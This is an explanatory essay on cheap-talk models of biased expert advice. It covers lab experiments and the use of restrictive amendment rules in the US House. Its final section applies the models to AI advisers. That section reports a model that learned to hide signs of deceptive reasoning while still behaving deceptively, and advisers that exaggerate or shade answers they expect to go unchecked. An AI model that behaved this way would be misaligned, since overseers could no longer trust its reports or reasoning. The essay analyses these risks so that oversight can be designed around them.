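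A second expert solves the problem by telling the chamber the right subsidy directly, so the chamber doesn't need to infer it from the road figure. Levy and Razin stress that this requires both experts to know exactly the same thing. Once experts are imprecise, the size of the bias matters again. Suppose the transport committee's subsidy figure is somewhat unreliable, and the chamber gives it a weight of 80 per cent and its own inference from the road figure 20 per cent. The farm committee then gains by overstating the road figure by about a tenth of its bias, which is 0.02 for a bias of 0.2 and 0.2 for a bias of 2.

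### Collusion, shared errors and hidden biases

All of these methods assume that the experts don't collude. Collusion is a more serious problem when an agreement between them would hold without enforcement, as it would under the lower-report rule. In the example of the subsidy and the road budget, both committees would also gain by agreeing to overstate, but each would be tempted to break the agreement. The table assumes that each committee is biased by 0.2 on its own subject only.

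| What the committees report | Farm committee's loss | Transport committee's loss | Chamber's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Both overstate by 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Only the transport committee overstates | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

If the transport committee keeps the agreement and overstates the subsidy, the farm committee does best to tell the truth about roads. The transport committee has the same incentive to break the agreement, so it fails. Battaglini proves that with squared losses the committees have no other stable way to answer. But his proof covers only a single occasion. Committees or lobbies that deal with each other for years could punish a partner who broke the agreement, which would make this method open to collusion too.

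The models also assume that the experts are right. If each is wrong one time in twenty and their errors are independent, both are wrong only one time in 400, and even then they would rarely name the same figure. Matching reports are therefore almost certainly correct. But if both experts rely on the same survey, and the survey is wrong one time in twenty, their reports match even when it is wrong, so the body gets no warning. Two AI advisers trained on the same data could fail in the same way.

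Errors that experts share because they use the same sources don't give either expert a reason to lie, since each still expects the other to report what it sees. Errors are easier to notice when the experts use different sources, but the resulting disagreements also make a lie harder to detect. A body choosing its experts therefore has to weigh the risk of unnoticed mistakes against the risk of dishonesty.

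Finally, the body has to know how its experts are biased. The lower-report rule fails if one of the experts secretly leans downward, because that expert will get the action it wants by reporting it. Krishna and Morgan's threats also depend on how large the biases are. In their example, the floor responds to reports of 0.6 and 0.5 by choosing 0.7. If the state is 0.5 and the farm member's bias is really 0.2, the farm member wants 0.7 and can get it by disagreeing.

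Battaglini's method needs less information. The body has to know the direction of each expert's bias but not its size, and the experts don't have to know each other's preferences in full. But a hidden bias on the subject an expert is asked about still makes the decision worse. If the transport committee secretly wanted the subsidy to be 0.1 higher, it would report 0.4 instead of 0.3, and the chamber would lose 0.01, as much as if it had let that committee set the subsidy.

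## What laboratory experiments with people show

In the models, a biased expert using direct cheap talk can convey no more than the finest partition. Researchers can test this limit in a laboratory, where they set the bias and know exactly what the expert knew. They regularly find *overcommunication*, in which experts reveal more than they would in any equilibrium and listeners believe them more than they should.

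### One expert and one listener

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, paired students at the University of California, Los Angeles, through computers. In each round, one student, the expert, saw a number drawn at random from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and told the other, the listener, what it was, truthfully or not. The listener then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The listener earned most by choosing the true number, while the expert earned most when the choice exceeded it by an amount d, which both students knew. No two students were paired more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

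Cai and Wang set d at 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. If each of the five numbers stands for a fifth of the scale, these values correspond to biases of about 0.05, 0.12, 0.2 and 0.4 in the uniform case. At 0.5, full honesty is an equilibrium, and at 4 the only equilibrium is babbling. The table compares the correlations in the most informative equilibrium with those they observed. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

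| d | State and message: equilibrium, observed | Message and action: equilibrium, observed | State and action: equilibrium, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.54 | 0.00, 0.21 |

As the model predicts, less information got through as the bias grew. But in the last three rows, messages tracked the state and listeners followed the messages more closely than they would in equilibrium.

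Overcommunication didn't necessarily help the listeners. At d = 4, they averaged 65.8 points, less than the 71.6 they could have expected from ignoring every message and choosing 5. The experts averaged 7.4 points more than they would have under babbling. These differences nearly cancel, so the average payoff across both roles was almost exactly the equilibrium prediction, even though the students weren't playing the equilibrium.

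Listeners discounted what they heard, but not enough. At d = 4, more than half of all messages were "9". After that message, the true number averaged 6.0 and the listeners' choices averaged 6.6. After "5", the true number averaged 3.3 and the choices averaged 4.3.

### Dislike of lying or limited reasoning

One possible explanation is that people defer to anyone who seems to know more than they do. Cai and Wang tested this in a session where the expert's information was unreliable. One time in ten, the expert saw a random number instead of the true one. Overcommunication continued at much the same level.

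Inexperience is another possibility. Cai and Wang found no movement toward equilibrium in a 31-round session at d = 4. But in an earlier experiment by Andreas Blume and colleagues, published in 2001, experts revealed less over time and listeners became less gullible. That experiment ran for 60 rounds, and everyone saw a summary of what other pairs had done. People may therefore need more feedback to learn than Cai and Wang gave them.

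Cai and Wang prefer explanations based on limits on reasoning. In a *level-k* model, people differ in how many steps ahead they think. The simplest experts tell the truth, and the simplest listeners believe them. Experts at the next level assume listeners will believe them and add their bias to the truth, while listeners at that level correct for this. The table shows how many of the 32 students in the long session fitted each pattern in each role, and how much each strategy would have earned on average against the other students' actual play.

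| Level | As expert | Students | Points | As listener | Students | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | tells the truth | 2 | 22.8 | believes the message | 3 | 58.2 |
| 1 | adds 4, up to a maximum of 9 | 8 | 46.1 | corrects for the added 4 | 3 | 71.9 |
| 2 | always says "9" | 10 | 48.7 | always chooses 5 | 11 | 71.6 |
| Best response to actual play | says "7" if the number is 1, otherwise "9" | 4 | 50.3 | chooses 2, 3, 3, 4 or 6 after "1", "3", "5", "7" or "9" | 9 | 76.6 |

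The remaining students, 8 as experts and 6 as listeners, fitted no pattern. When Cai and Wang assumed that these students acted like level 0 half the time and at random the other half, the model came close to the actual correlations and payoffs. It fitted less well when they assumed a mixture of levels 0 and 1, so its fit depends partly on how they treated the students they couldn't classify. They also tried a model in which people understand each other's behavior correctly but make mistakes, especially ones that lose them few points. It matched the correlations fairly well but predicted that experts would earn 23.5 points, while they actually earned 37.4.

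A dislike of lying could also make experts reveal more than they would in equilibrium, as in Kartik's model. But listeners in that model know how much to discount, so on average they can't do worse than if they ignored the expert. Cai and Wang's listeners did do worse at d = 4, so a dislike of lying can't be the whole explanation. The two students who usually told the truth as experts also usually believed what they heard as listeners. Disliking lies gives a person no reason to think others are honest, so these two may not have thought about the other side's incentives. Two people are too few to show much, though.

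In *Pinocchio's Pupil*, Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009) used a similar game, with the numbers 1 to 5 and a bias of 0, 1 or 2, and recorded where experts looked on a screen of payoffs. Experts looked more at their own payoffs than at the listener's, and spent a disproportionate amount of time on the payoffs for the true number. Those whose messages suggested a particular level of reasoning also tended to look at the payoffs they would need to consider at that level.

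The larger the lie, the more the experts' pupils widened around the time they sent the message. Either guilt or the effort of working out what to say could cause this. Wang and colleagues think the gaze data fit effort better, because it isn't obvious why guilt alone would make different experts look at different payoffs. They can't rule out guilt, though, and the experiment's abstract wording may have made lying feel more innocent than it would elsewhere. They describe the study as exploratory.

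They also estimated that a listener who had both the expert's messages and gaze data could have earned 16 to 21 per cent more. Together, the messages and gaze predicted the true number about twice as often as equilibrium reasoning did.

### Open and closed rules

Battaglini and colleagues ran experiments with students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology to test Gilligan and Krehbiel's theory of legislative committees. The six main treatments had 320 participants, and variations on them had another 233. The state was a number from 0 to 100, and the biases were 10 and 20, which correspond to 0.1 and 0.2 on the scale used so far.

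In the two-expert treatments, one student played the floor, another the farm member and a third the budget member. The two members were the experts and had equal and opposite biases. Both saw the state, then sent messages simultaneously. Under the closed rule, where the status quo was 0.5, the farm member proposed the bill and the budget member commented on the state. A third arrangement had one expert and an open rule. Each student kept the same role for 30 rounds, and in the main treatments the computer formed new groups after every round.

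The table shows the floor's average losses, converted to the 0-to-1 scale. The last column gives the finest partition for one expert and Gilligan and Krehbiel's 1989 equilibrium for two experts.

| Bias and procedure | Informational loss | Distributional loss | Total | Total in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, one expert, open rule | 0.0125 | 0.0010 | 0.0134 | 0.0308 |
| 0.1, two experts, open rule | 0.0093 | 0.0001 | 0.0094 | 0.0053 |
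| 0.1, two experts, closed rule | 0.0087 | 0.0044 | 0.0131 | 0.0073 |
| 0.2, one expert, open rule | 0.0377 | 0.0006 | 0.0383 | 0.0608 |
| 0.2, two experts, open rule | 0.0301 | 0.0007 | 0.0307 | 0.0427 |
| 0.2, two experts, closed rule | 0.0326 | 0.0042 | 0.0368 | 0.0187 |

Battaglini and colleagues tested three principles that they drew from Gilligan and Krehbiel. Their data strongly support the first, that more extreme biases reduce the information that reaches the floor. In the two-expert treatments, which had four sessions each, the floor did better under both rules in every session with a bias of 0.1 than in any session with a bias of 0.2. This is also evidence against Krishna and Morgan's open-rule equilibrium, in which two opposed experts reveal everything at either bias.

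The second principle, that the open rule is fairer to the floor, also held. The distributional loss was close to zero under the open rule and about 0.004 under the closed rule. Farm members used their proposal power much as Gilligan and Krehbiel predicted. They proposed almost exactly their own ideal in 70 per cent of rounds at a bias of 0.1 and in 53 per cent at 0.2. They proposed the floor's ideal only about 3 per cent of the time.

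The results gave little support to the third principle, that the closed rule is more informative. The informational loss under the closed rule was slightly lower at a bias of 0.1 and slightly higher at 0.2, but neither difference was statistically significant. The result at 0.2 is more damaging to the theory, because the closed rule should have cut the loss there from 0.043 to 0.017.

At a bias of 0.1, the closed rule did better when the budget member, who was the second expert, could name a range of states instead of a single figure, as Gilligan and Krehbiel had originally allowed. When Battaglini and colleagues tested this, the informational loss under the closed rule fell to 0.0047, about half that under the open rule. The floor's total loss was also lower under the closed rule, at 0.0075 compared with 0.0094, but not significantly. At a bias of 0.2, allowing a range made little difference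 to the comparison between the rules. The closed rule's informational advantage may therefore depend on whether the second expert can name a range.

In the main treatments, the floor did better overall under the open rule, but the difference was only marginally significant at a bias of 0.1 and not significant at 0.2. Battaglini and colleagues see this as weak support for Gilligan and Krehbiel, who predicted an advantage for the open rule only at the smaller bias. But Gilligan and Krehbiel also predicted that the closed rule would cut the floor's total loss by more than half at the larger bias, which did not happen.

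### How the floor handled conflicting advice

Under the open rule, the farm member claimed a state above the true one and the budget member claimed a state below it in more than 95 per cent of rounds. At a bias of 0.1, the two members' ideal actions were at most 0.2 apart, but their claims were 0.48 apart on average. At a bias of 0.2, the claims were 0.75 apart on average. Members often claimed the highest or lowest possible state, and when both did so, the floor learned only that the state lay somewhere in a wide middle range.

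The average of the two claims was often a good guide, but the floor sometimes ignored both and chose 0.5. At a bias of 0.2, it chose almost exactly 0.5 in 11 per cent of rounds, although the state was that close to 0.5 in only half of one per cent. Battaglini and colleagues call this the *confusion effect*. Gilligan and Krehbiel had assumed that the floor would respond to conflicting reports this way. In their equilibrium, however, it happens only for states near the middle, whereas the students' reports almost always conflicted.

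A second expert helped less than expected, perhaps because of confusion. Adding the budget member as a second expert lowered the floor's loss by about 30 per cent at a bias of 0.1 and 20 per cent at 0.2, but neither reduction was statistically significant. With so few sessions, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. When the same students stayed together for all 30 rounds at a bias of 0.1, the loss was 0.0046 with two experts and 0.0111 with one, a significant difference. Groups may learn to interpret opposed experts once they know how much each one exaggerates.

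The single experts overcommunicated, as in earlier experiments. At a bias of 0.1, the floor lost less than half of what it would have lost under the finest partition. The outcomes didn't look much like a partition. Actions rose with the state but leveled off toward the top, and at a bias of 0.2 they clustered around 0.8 for states above about 0.6. Kartik's model of costly lying produces this kind of pattern, because experts in it reveal low states and lump high ones together. Experts who simply add their bias until they reach the top of the scale would produce a similar pattern, so these results don't show which explanation is right.

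This candor weakens one argument for giving up the right to amend. With a single expert and a bias of 0.1, the floor's loss under the open rule was 0.0134, lower than the 0.0153 in Gilligan and Krehbiel's closed-rule equilibrium with one committee. But Battaglini and colleagues didn't test a single committee under a closed rule, where people might also reveal more than the theory predicts.

### Several subjects and several audiences

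Battaglini's method for a decision with two parts is to ask each expert about the part on which it has no reason to mislead. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested a setting of this kind and found that experts revealed all their information only in particular cases and usually conveyed just part of it. Experts exaggerated, and listeners used different rules of thumb depending on how the experts were biased. Some of these rules were not the best response to what the listeners had heard.

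An earlier version of their paper, *Communication With Multiple Senders and Multiple Dimensions*, attributes most of the failure to the listeners. The experts' messages contained enough information for listeners to work out nearly the whole truth. Listeners used almost all of that information when they could tell in advance from the experts' biases whom to trust, as when a farm committee has no bias about roads. When every expert had some reason to mislead, listeners needed to combine what they heard about the two subjects, but they tended to treat each subject as a separate choice.

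Other experiments with two experts have had mixed results. According to Battaglini and colleagues, a 2015 experiment by Ernest Lai, Wooyoung Lim and Joseph Wang found that listeners made better decisions with two experts than with one in a simple problem with several dimensions. In a 2016 experiment by William Minozzi and Jonathan Woon, which used a single dimension and kept the experts' biases private, the experts exaggerated and listeners averaged their claims.

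Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, studied one expert who speaks to several listeners. As with one listener, experts conveyed more information in games that have an honest equilibrium than in games where the only equilibrium is babbling. They also found clear evidence that adding a second listener changes communication between the expert and the first. This supports the basic idea behind Farrell and Gibbons's model, that an expert's credibility with one listener depends on who else is listening.

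### How far the results reach

The most stable findings are that larger biases reduce communication and that a single biased expert still reveals more than equilibrium allows. Researchers have found both patterns in Los Angeles and Hong Kong, with coarse and fine scales. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese students in both the five-number game from *Pinocchio's Pupil* and a simpler three-number version. The benefit to listeners is less consistent. At d = 2, Cai and Wang's listeners earned less than they would have in equilibrium in the main sessions, but more in a session with gentler penalties for misses and slightly different messages.

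The stakes in these experiments were small. The Hong Kong students earned about US$16 on average for an hour and a half. Cai and Wang raised the pay in their long session to encourage learning. Students earned about $13 to $45 plus a $5 fee, but overcommunication persisted. Neither experiment shows how a stock analyst would behave with a career at stake. Higher stakes would give experts more to gain from lying, but also give listeners more reason to be suspicious.

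The experimenters also set the students' preferences by paying them according to a formula, and in most of these games they told everyone the adviser's exact bias. This tests the theory cleanly, but it can't show how far a real committee's wishes differ from those of its parent chamber, or how people judge advice when they have to guess the adviser's motives. Students who play a game for two hours may also differ from legislators and lobbyists who have spent years learning to interpret one another's exaggerations.

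The Hong Kong experiment leaves out several parts of the argument about legislative procedure. The experts were told the state, so the experiment didn't test whether a closed rule encourages a committee to study a subject. The software enforced the rule, so the floor could not break its promise not to amend. One student played the whole floor, so truthful advice could not do the harm it can do to a group whose members vote against each other. The status quo was also the best choice for a floor with no information, so students could safely fall back on it when they distrusted a bill, an option a real legislature may not have.

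## What the record of the US Congress shows

Outside the laboratory, nobody can observe exactly how biased a congressional committee is or what it knows, so political scientists test the informational theory indirectly. They look at who sits on committees and which bills the House of Representatives protects from amendment. Two rival theories make predictions about the same facts.

In Gilligan and Krehbiel's theory, the floor wants committees that keep it well informed. Committees with less bias convey more information, so most committees should resemble the chamber. Restrictive rules, which limit or forbid amendments, should go to committees that are expert, moderate or divided between members who lean in opposite directions.

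In the *distributive* theory, members want different benefits for their districts. Those who care most about farm subsidies join the Agriculture Committee, others join the committees that matter to them, and each group lets the others set policy in their own areas. Committees should then consist largely of *preference outliers*, members whose preferences are far from those of the chamber as a whole. Restrictive rules stop the rest of the House from undoing the bargain on the floor.

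In the *partisan* theory, procedure serves the majority party. Marshall (1999), in *Party Leaders and the House Rules Committee*, argues that as a majority becomes more united, its members gain more from letting leaders coordinate them. The leaders work through the Rules Committee, which writes the *special rule* that sets the terms of debate for most major bills. If this theory is right, restrictive rules should protect the party's bills, and votes on those rules should follow party lines.

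### Who sits on committees

In *Are Congressional Committees Composed of Preference Outliers?*, Krehbiel (1990) used interest groups' ratings of members of Congress from 1979 to 1986 to test whether standing committees were more extreme than the whole chamber and whether their members were more alike. With few exceptions, he could not confidently reject the hypothesis that committee and chamber had the same preferences.

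That is weaker than showing that they had the same preferences. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 35, and a committee has 40 members. An ordinary test at the 5 per cent level detects a difference between the committee's average and the chamber's only if the observed gap is at least about 11 points. It would miss a true gap of 10 points more than half the time. Ratings don't measure bias on a particular bill, but in the uniform model a bias of a tenth of the scale limits an expert to two distinct messages.

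The best-known evidence for outliers has problems too. Barry Weingast and William Marshall (who did not write the partisan study) reported in 1988 that many committees had preferences far from the chamber's. *The Committee Outlier Debate* attributes that result mainly to errors in how they applied their methods. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal later found that most committees in most Congresses were not outliers, according to the review in *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (Ambrus, Sándor and You, 2012).

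Hall and Grofman (1990), in *The Committee Assignment Process and the Conditional Nature of Committee Bias*, expect committees to be unrepresentative only under certain conditions. They consider House floor votes, which most of these studies use, the wrong evidence for testing this. One problem is that ratings based on floor votes combine many subjects. A committee of 20 liberals and 20 conservatives from farm districts could match the chamber's average rating exactly, even if all 40 wanted higher farm subsidies than the chamber did.

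Better data on committee membership still couldn't show whether the informational or the partisan theory is right. *Outlying committees in the statehouse* points out that both predict most committees will be representative of their chamber. Finding many outliers would instead support the distributive theory.

### Which bills get restrictive rules

The choice of rule looks like a better test. In his 1991 book, *Information and Legislative Organization*, Krehbiel reported that restrictive rules went more often to specialized committees and less often to committees whose preferences were far from the chamber's, as the informational theory predicts.

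In *Procedural Choice and the House Committee on Rules* (1996), Dion and Huber argued that such tests had neglected the Rules Committee's own preferences. In their model, restrictive rules help pass policies that are away from the House's center. For example, suppose the median member wants a policy of 0.5, the status quo is 0.2 and a committee's bill would set 0.75. Under an open rule, the House would amend the bill to 0.5. If the only alternative to a closed rule is no bill, the median member accepts the closed rule, because 0.75 is closer to 0.5 than 0.2 is. The committee benefits from the closed rule without giving the House any information.

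Dion and Huber examined the rules assigned between 1975 and 1984 and found support for taking the Rules Committee's preferences into account. Krehbiel contested their account in a 1997 reply, *Restrictive Rules Reconsidered*. In the example, the outcome depends on what happens after the House rejects a rule. If the Rules Committee must then offer an open rule, the median member can get 0.5 by rejecting the restrictive rule, and has no reason to accept 0.75 unless the restriction brings something in return, such as information.

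Ambrus, Sándor and You tested the model in which a committee hears from a biased lobbyist before it advises the floor. That model predicts closed rules when the lobbyist's bias is small and open rules when it is large. They couldn't observe the lobbyists, so they treated each bill's sponsor as the informed party. Their data cover 541 votes on final passage between 2001 and the start of 2011. They measured preferences with scores from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), calculated from members' voting records. They measured a sponsor's bias as the distance between the sponsor's score and the majority leader's.

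The estimated chance of a restrictive rule fell from above 90 per cent for sponsors very close to the majority leader to about 60 per cent for sponsors 0.45 away. On average, the chance was about 5 percentage points lower for each extra 0.1 of distance. Restrictive rules included both closed rules and *structured* rules, which allow only amendments the Rules Committee selects. When Ambrus, Sándor and You separated the types, they found that fully closed rules became less common with distance and fully open rules more common, while the frequency of the types in between hardly changed.

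This result is fragile. Distance accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in rules. The estimate shrank by about three-quarters and lost statistical significance when they controlled for differences between committees and between Congresses. It also lost significance when they measured preferences with the Speaker's score or with ratings from a liberal advocacy group. They argue that the version without controls is the right test, because a committee tends to receive bills from similar sponsors and the controls remove comparisons between committees. But without the controls, any other lasting difference between committees, such as a tradition of protecting tax bills from amendment, could also produce the pattern.

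Using the majority leader to represent the floor is also a problem, because the floor in the informational theory is the median member. The leader's score was 0.590 in 2005–06 and −0.395 in 2007–08, after the Democrats took control. In a closely divided House, the median member is usually one of the majority's moderates, some way from either leader. If bills from sponsors close to the majority leader get more protection, the partisan theory explains that at least as well as the informational theory does.

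A second finding was more robust. When a bill falls within the subjects of several committees, the House makes one of them primary. In 128 of 175 such cases (73 per cent), the primary committee was the one whose chair's preferences were closest to the sponsor's. These bills had slightly more than three possible committees on average, so a random choice would have picked the closest about a third of the time. The link between the sponsor's and the committee's preferences remained significant with the controls and with the other measures.

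The link fits the prediction that the floor sends a mildly biased informant to a like-minded committee, but it could also arise without any such plan. The House's parliamentarians recommend a committee based on a bill's subject, and members often write bills on subjects their own committees handle. Because the study measures a committee by its chair, a chair who sponsors a bill matches the committee perfectly.

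Marshall tested the informational, distributive and partisan explanations against one another. He estimated how features of a bill and its committee affected the chance of a restrictive rule in 1981–84, under a Democratic majority, and in 1995–98, under a Republican one. He concluded that the results largely rule out the informational explanation, and that restrictive rules increasingly served the majority party's policy goals. He also found that majority members became more united in votes on special rules over a longer period.

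### The spread of restrictive rules

Majority leaders haven't always controlled the Rules Committee. According to the *Survey of Activities of the House Committee on Rules* (2025), a coalition of southern Democrats and Republicans dominated it from 1937 to 1961 and sometimes kept the leaders' bills off the floor. In 1975, the Democrats let their Speaker appoint the party's members of the committee, subject to the party's approval.

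Restrictions then spread quickly. Ambrus, Sándor and You, citing Stanley Bach and Steven Smith, report that 15.7 per cent of special rules limited amendments in 1975–76, 28.8 per cent in 1981–82 and 44.6 per cent in 1985–86. In 2023–24, the House Rules Committee counted 115 closed rules, 83 structured rules, no open rules and one *modified open* rule, a type that may cap the time for amendments or require members to publish them beforehand.

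Closed rules have since become even more common. Bloomberg Government's *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members' Power to Change Bills* (2026) counts 95 in 2025, covering about 84 per cent of the measures that the Rules Committee sent to the floor. According to the House Rules Committee Democrats, the count had reached 117 by about March 2026, more than in the whole of the previous two-year Congress. When the Democrats last held the majority, from 2019 to 2023, they also approved no open rules, and about half of their rules were closed. The last fully open rule dates from 2014.

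Comparisons over time require some care because one special rule now often covers several bills. LegBranch's *How the House Rules Committee started multitasking* explains that through 2010, leaders nearly always gave each major bill its own rule. In 2023–24, 67 rules covered 183 measures, so the figures for recent years count measures rather than rules. These figures also leave out bills that the House passes by suspending its rules, a procedure that forbids amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. The Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules* reports that the House adopted nearly every such motion in 2023 and 2024, after an average of about 12 minutes.

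These changes are hard to explain as a reward for information. In the informational theory, whether the floor restricts amendments to a committee's bills depends on the committee's expertise and bias, and it's unlikely that almost every committee came to deserve that protection at about the same time. Virginia Foxx, the Republican who chairs the Rules Committee, instead pointed to votes, telling Bloomberg Government that a narrow margin forces the majority to be careful about which bills and amendments reach the floor. Her colleague Chip Roy said that clearly partisan bills will be closed to amendments when the majority has three seats to spare, and that Democrats would do the same.

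The share of amendments blocked also differs by party. According to the House Rules Committee Democrats' *How Donald Trump Stole Congress* (2025), the committee under Speaker Mike Johnson blocked 89 per cent of Democratic amendments, 64 per cent of bipartisan ones and 54 per cent of Republican ones. The report is partisan, but its overall figure for 2025, nearly 80 per cent blocked, agrees with Bloomberg Government's count. Part of the gap between the parties may exist because a minority submits more amendments meant to embarrass the majority. The Republican figure shows that leaders also restrict their own members, partly to protect bills from amendments by the party's more extreme wing.

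### Votes on the rules themselves

Members can vote down any special rule that doesn't benefit them, but after rejecting one in 2002, the House did not reject another until 2023. It then rejected seven in 2023–24 and two in 2025. Krehbiel's view that restrictions need the consent of a majority is therefore literally true.

Members give that consent for many reasons, though, some of which have little to do with what a committee knows. In Roll Call's *These House votes were once routine. Now they're nail-biters* (2026), Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, recalled that a former Rules Committee chairman had told him he could vote his conscience on a bill but had better not vote against the rule. In January 2026, the House adopted one rule by 214 votes to 213, after an Iowa representative secured the promise of a meeting with a Cabinet member about ethanol. That September, two Democrats made up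 for five Republican defections on another rule, according to Roll Call's *Rule for debate on mining, whales, socialism measures squeaks by* (2026).

Special rules can also prevent votes on other subjects. In September 2025, the House voted 213 to 211 for a rule that blocked a fast-track procedure for ending President Trump's emergency tariffs. In February 2026, the Rules Committee added an extension of the block to a rule for three unrelated bills, according to Roll Call's *House Rules Committee moves to protect Trump's tariffs from congressional disapproval* (2026). The committee's senior Democrat said that members had been about to get a chance to end the tariffs.

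A case from the same winter comes close to what Dion and Huber described. The Rules Committee blocked every Republican amendment to extend expiring health insurance subsidies. Four Republicans then joined Democrats in signing a *discharge petition*, which brings a bill to the floor over the leaders' objections if 218 members sign. In January 2026, the House passed a three-year extension of the subsidies. A majority was therefore willing to support a policy that the leaders had used a closed rule to keep off the floor. The blocked amendments may have differed from the bill that passed, but it is difficult to see what information the House gained by not voting on them.

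### Whether committees work harder under protection

The informational theory also predicts that committees will study a subject more when they expect the floor not to change their bills. This could be true even if leaders restrict amendments for partisan reasons, because the protection gives a committee the same incentive to study whatever the leaders' motive.

Some recent evidence supports this. McKissick (2024), in *Legislating Under Restrictive Rules in the United States House of Representatives*, finds that committees hold more hearings under restrictive rules, and suggests that this is because their work is safer from changes on the floor. But committees may hold more hearings on important bills, which leaders also have more reason to protect with such rules. Hearings are also an imperfect sign of expertise, because members can use them to attract publicity.

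The loss of open rules had no obvious effect on how many hearings the House Agriculture Committee held. The Congressional Research Service's *House Full Committee Hearings* lists from 3 to 39 hearings per two-year Congress. The average per Congress was about 19 from 2001 to 2014 and about 21 from 2015 to 2024, when there were no open rules. These figures cover only one committee and exclude its subcommittees, so they can't settle the matter.

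Casey Burgat, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government that the present system gives committees less reason to work out bipartisan compromises. His point matters for Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, which assumes that the committee writes the bill the closed rule protects. If party leaders can rewrite the bill before it reaches the floor, or choose which version the House will consider, the closed rule protects the leaders' work instead. The committee then has no more reason to become expert than it would under an open rule, and perhaps less.

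### Why the theories are hard to tell apart

The informational theory accounts for what a restriction can do better than it explains why the modern House restricts almost everything. Most of the tests that support its prediction about committee membership use broad ideological scores, which might miss a committee's bias on its own subject. Its prediction about rules had some support in data from before the mid-1990s, but the partisan theory has explained more since then. The distributive theory does poorly in tests that use the same scores, though they are a poor measure of the particular benefits members want.

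In a 2001 review cited by Ambrus, Sándor and You, Tim Groseclose and David King compared four theories of committees, including these three, with a list of known facts and found that no theory fitted all the facts. More than one of the theories can also be true at once. A party's leaders may appoint loyal members to a committee, let them trade favors for their districts and still rely on them to find out whether a bill will work.

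Growing party unity makes the two theories even harder to separate. If the majority's members largely agree, a committee chair close to the party's leaders will also be close to most of the people who vote for the rule. A restrictive rule for that chair's bill could reward moderate expertise or protect the party's program, and both theories predict the same vote. Members also adapt to the rules they expect. When the Rules Committee intends to close a bill to amendment, it doesn't invite amendments, so nobody can know how many amendments members would have offered or how the House would have voted on them.

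To distinguish the theories, researchers would need to know what a committee had learned before the House chose a rule, and to compare similar bills considered under different rules. That comparison has become almost impossible because, of the 199 open, modified open, structured and closed rules the Rules Committee counted in 2023–24, only one left members broadly free to offer amendments.

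## What the models predict for AI advisers

AI advisers are easier to study than legislators because a developer can ask an AI system the same question thousands of times and vary the facts each time, while nobody can find out what a congressional committee would have reported if the facts had been different. It is less clear whether cheap talk is the right model for AI advisers.

Suppose a laboratory's safety committee has to decide how much computer access to give a new AI system, on a scale from 0 to 1. It consults an older system that has processed all the test results. This adviser favors 0.1 more access than the committee would choose if it also knew the results. If the adviser meets every assumption of the cheap-talk model, it can credibly say only "low" or "high", and "high" covers everything above 0.3. The committee's expected loss is 0.031. A company board or a regulator would have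 the same problem with an adviser that favored a merger or a product launch, as long as a median member made the decision.

### Unstable goals and unmeasured biases

The model assumes an adviser that acts as if it had one goal. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, write that an AI system's "preferences" can be read literally, as the rewards used in training, or as shorthand for coherent behavior, whatever produces it. They expect commercial pressure to make systems more coherent. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, warn that systems built on neural networks may have different preferences in different contexts, or may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Goals also depend on instructions, so a bias that a developer measures under one set may not carry over to another.

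Some biases are easy to know. A shop's sales assistant favors purchases, and customers can take that into account. A bias that a system picked up by accident in training is harder, because even the developer may not know its size or direction. Bergemann and colleagues use the same squared losses as the earlier sections and describe the developer's beliefs about the bias as a probability distribution. They measure interpretability by the spread of that distribution, since studying a system's behavior and inner workings should narrow it. If the system is left to decide freely, then

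expected loss = (average bias)² + variance of the bias

Suppose the safety committee is 90 per cent sure that the older system's bias is 0.1 but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.5. The average bias is 0.14, and the expected loss from letting the system decide is 0.034. If the bias were known to be 0.14, the loss would be only 0.020. The best ceiling is 1 minus the square root of the expected squared bias, which is about 0.82 here, and it lowers the loss from 0.034 to 0.021. With a bias known to be 0.14, the best ceiling lowers the loss from 0.020 to 0.016. The committee would therefore gain from learning more about the bias even if its average estimate stayed the same.

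### Advice that someone can check

A committee can check much of what an AI adviser says by running its code, repeating its calculations and looking up the test results it cites. Verifiable disclosure is a better model for these claims than cheap talk, and a committee that knows a test was run can treat silence about the result as a bad sign. The overall judgment that a system is safe enough for a certain level of access is harder to check before the decision.

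Training can also penalize false statements. Suppose graders check one answer in ten and impose a penalty of 2.5 times the square of any misstatement. The average penalty is then 0.25 times that square, as in the earlier example of Kartik's model with k = 0.25. The adviser would still exaggerate, but the committee could correct for most of the exaggeration. This works only if the penalty also affects answers that nobody checks. If the adviser can tell which questions the graders will check, k is 2.5 for those questions and zero for the rest.

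Many systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and the committee can read it for signs of the adviser's motives. If nobody graded that reasoning in training, the system has had little reason to shape it for readers. If developers penalize reasoning that looks deceptive, the system can avoid the penalty by no longer deceiving or by no longer writing the deception down. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which an OpenAI model learned to hide the signs of deceptive reasoning but continued the behavior. Penalizing suspicious reasoning can therefore turn it into cheap talk, even though penalizing false answers moves the answers away from cheap talk.

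### Whether a fixed model has committed itself

In the safety committee's case, an adviser that could commit itself before seeing the test results would promise to tell the truth, and both it and the committee would be better off. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) describes the sender's ability to commit as the fundamental difference between cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion. Researchers disagree about which of the two models fits AI.

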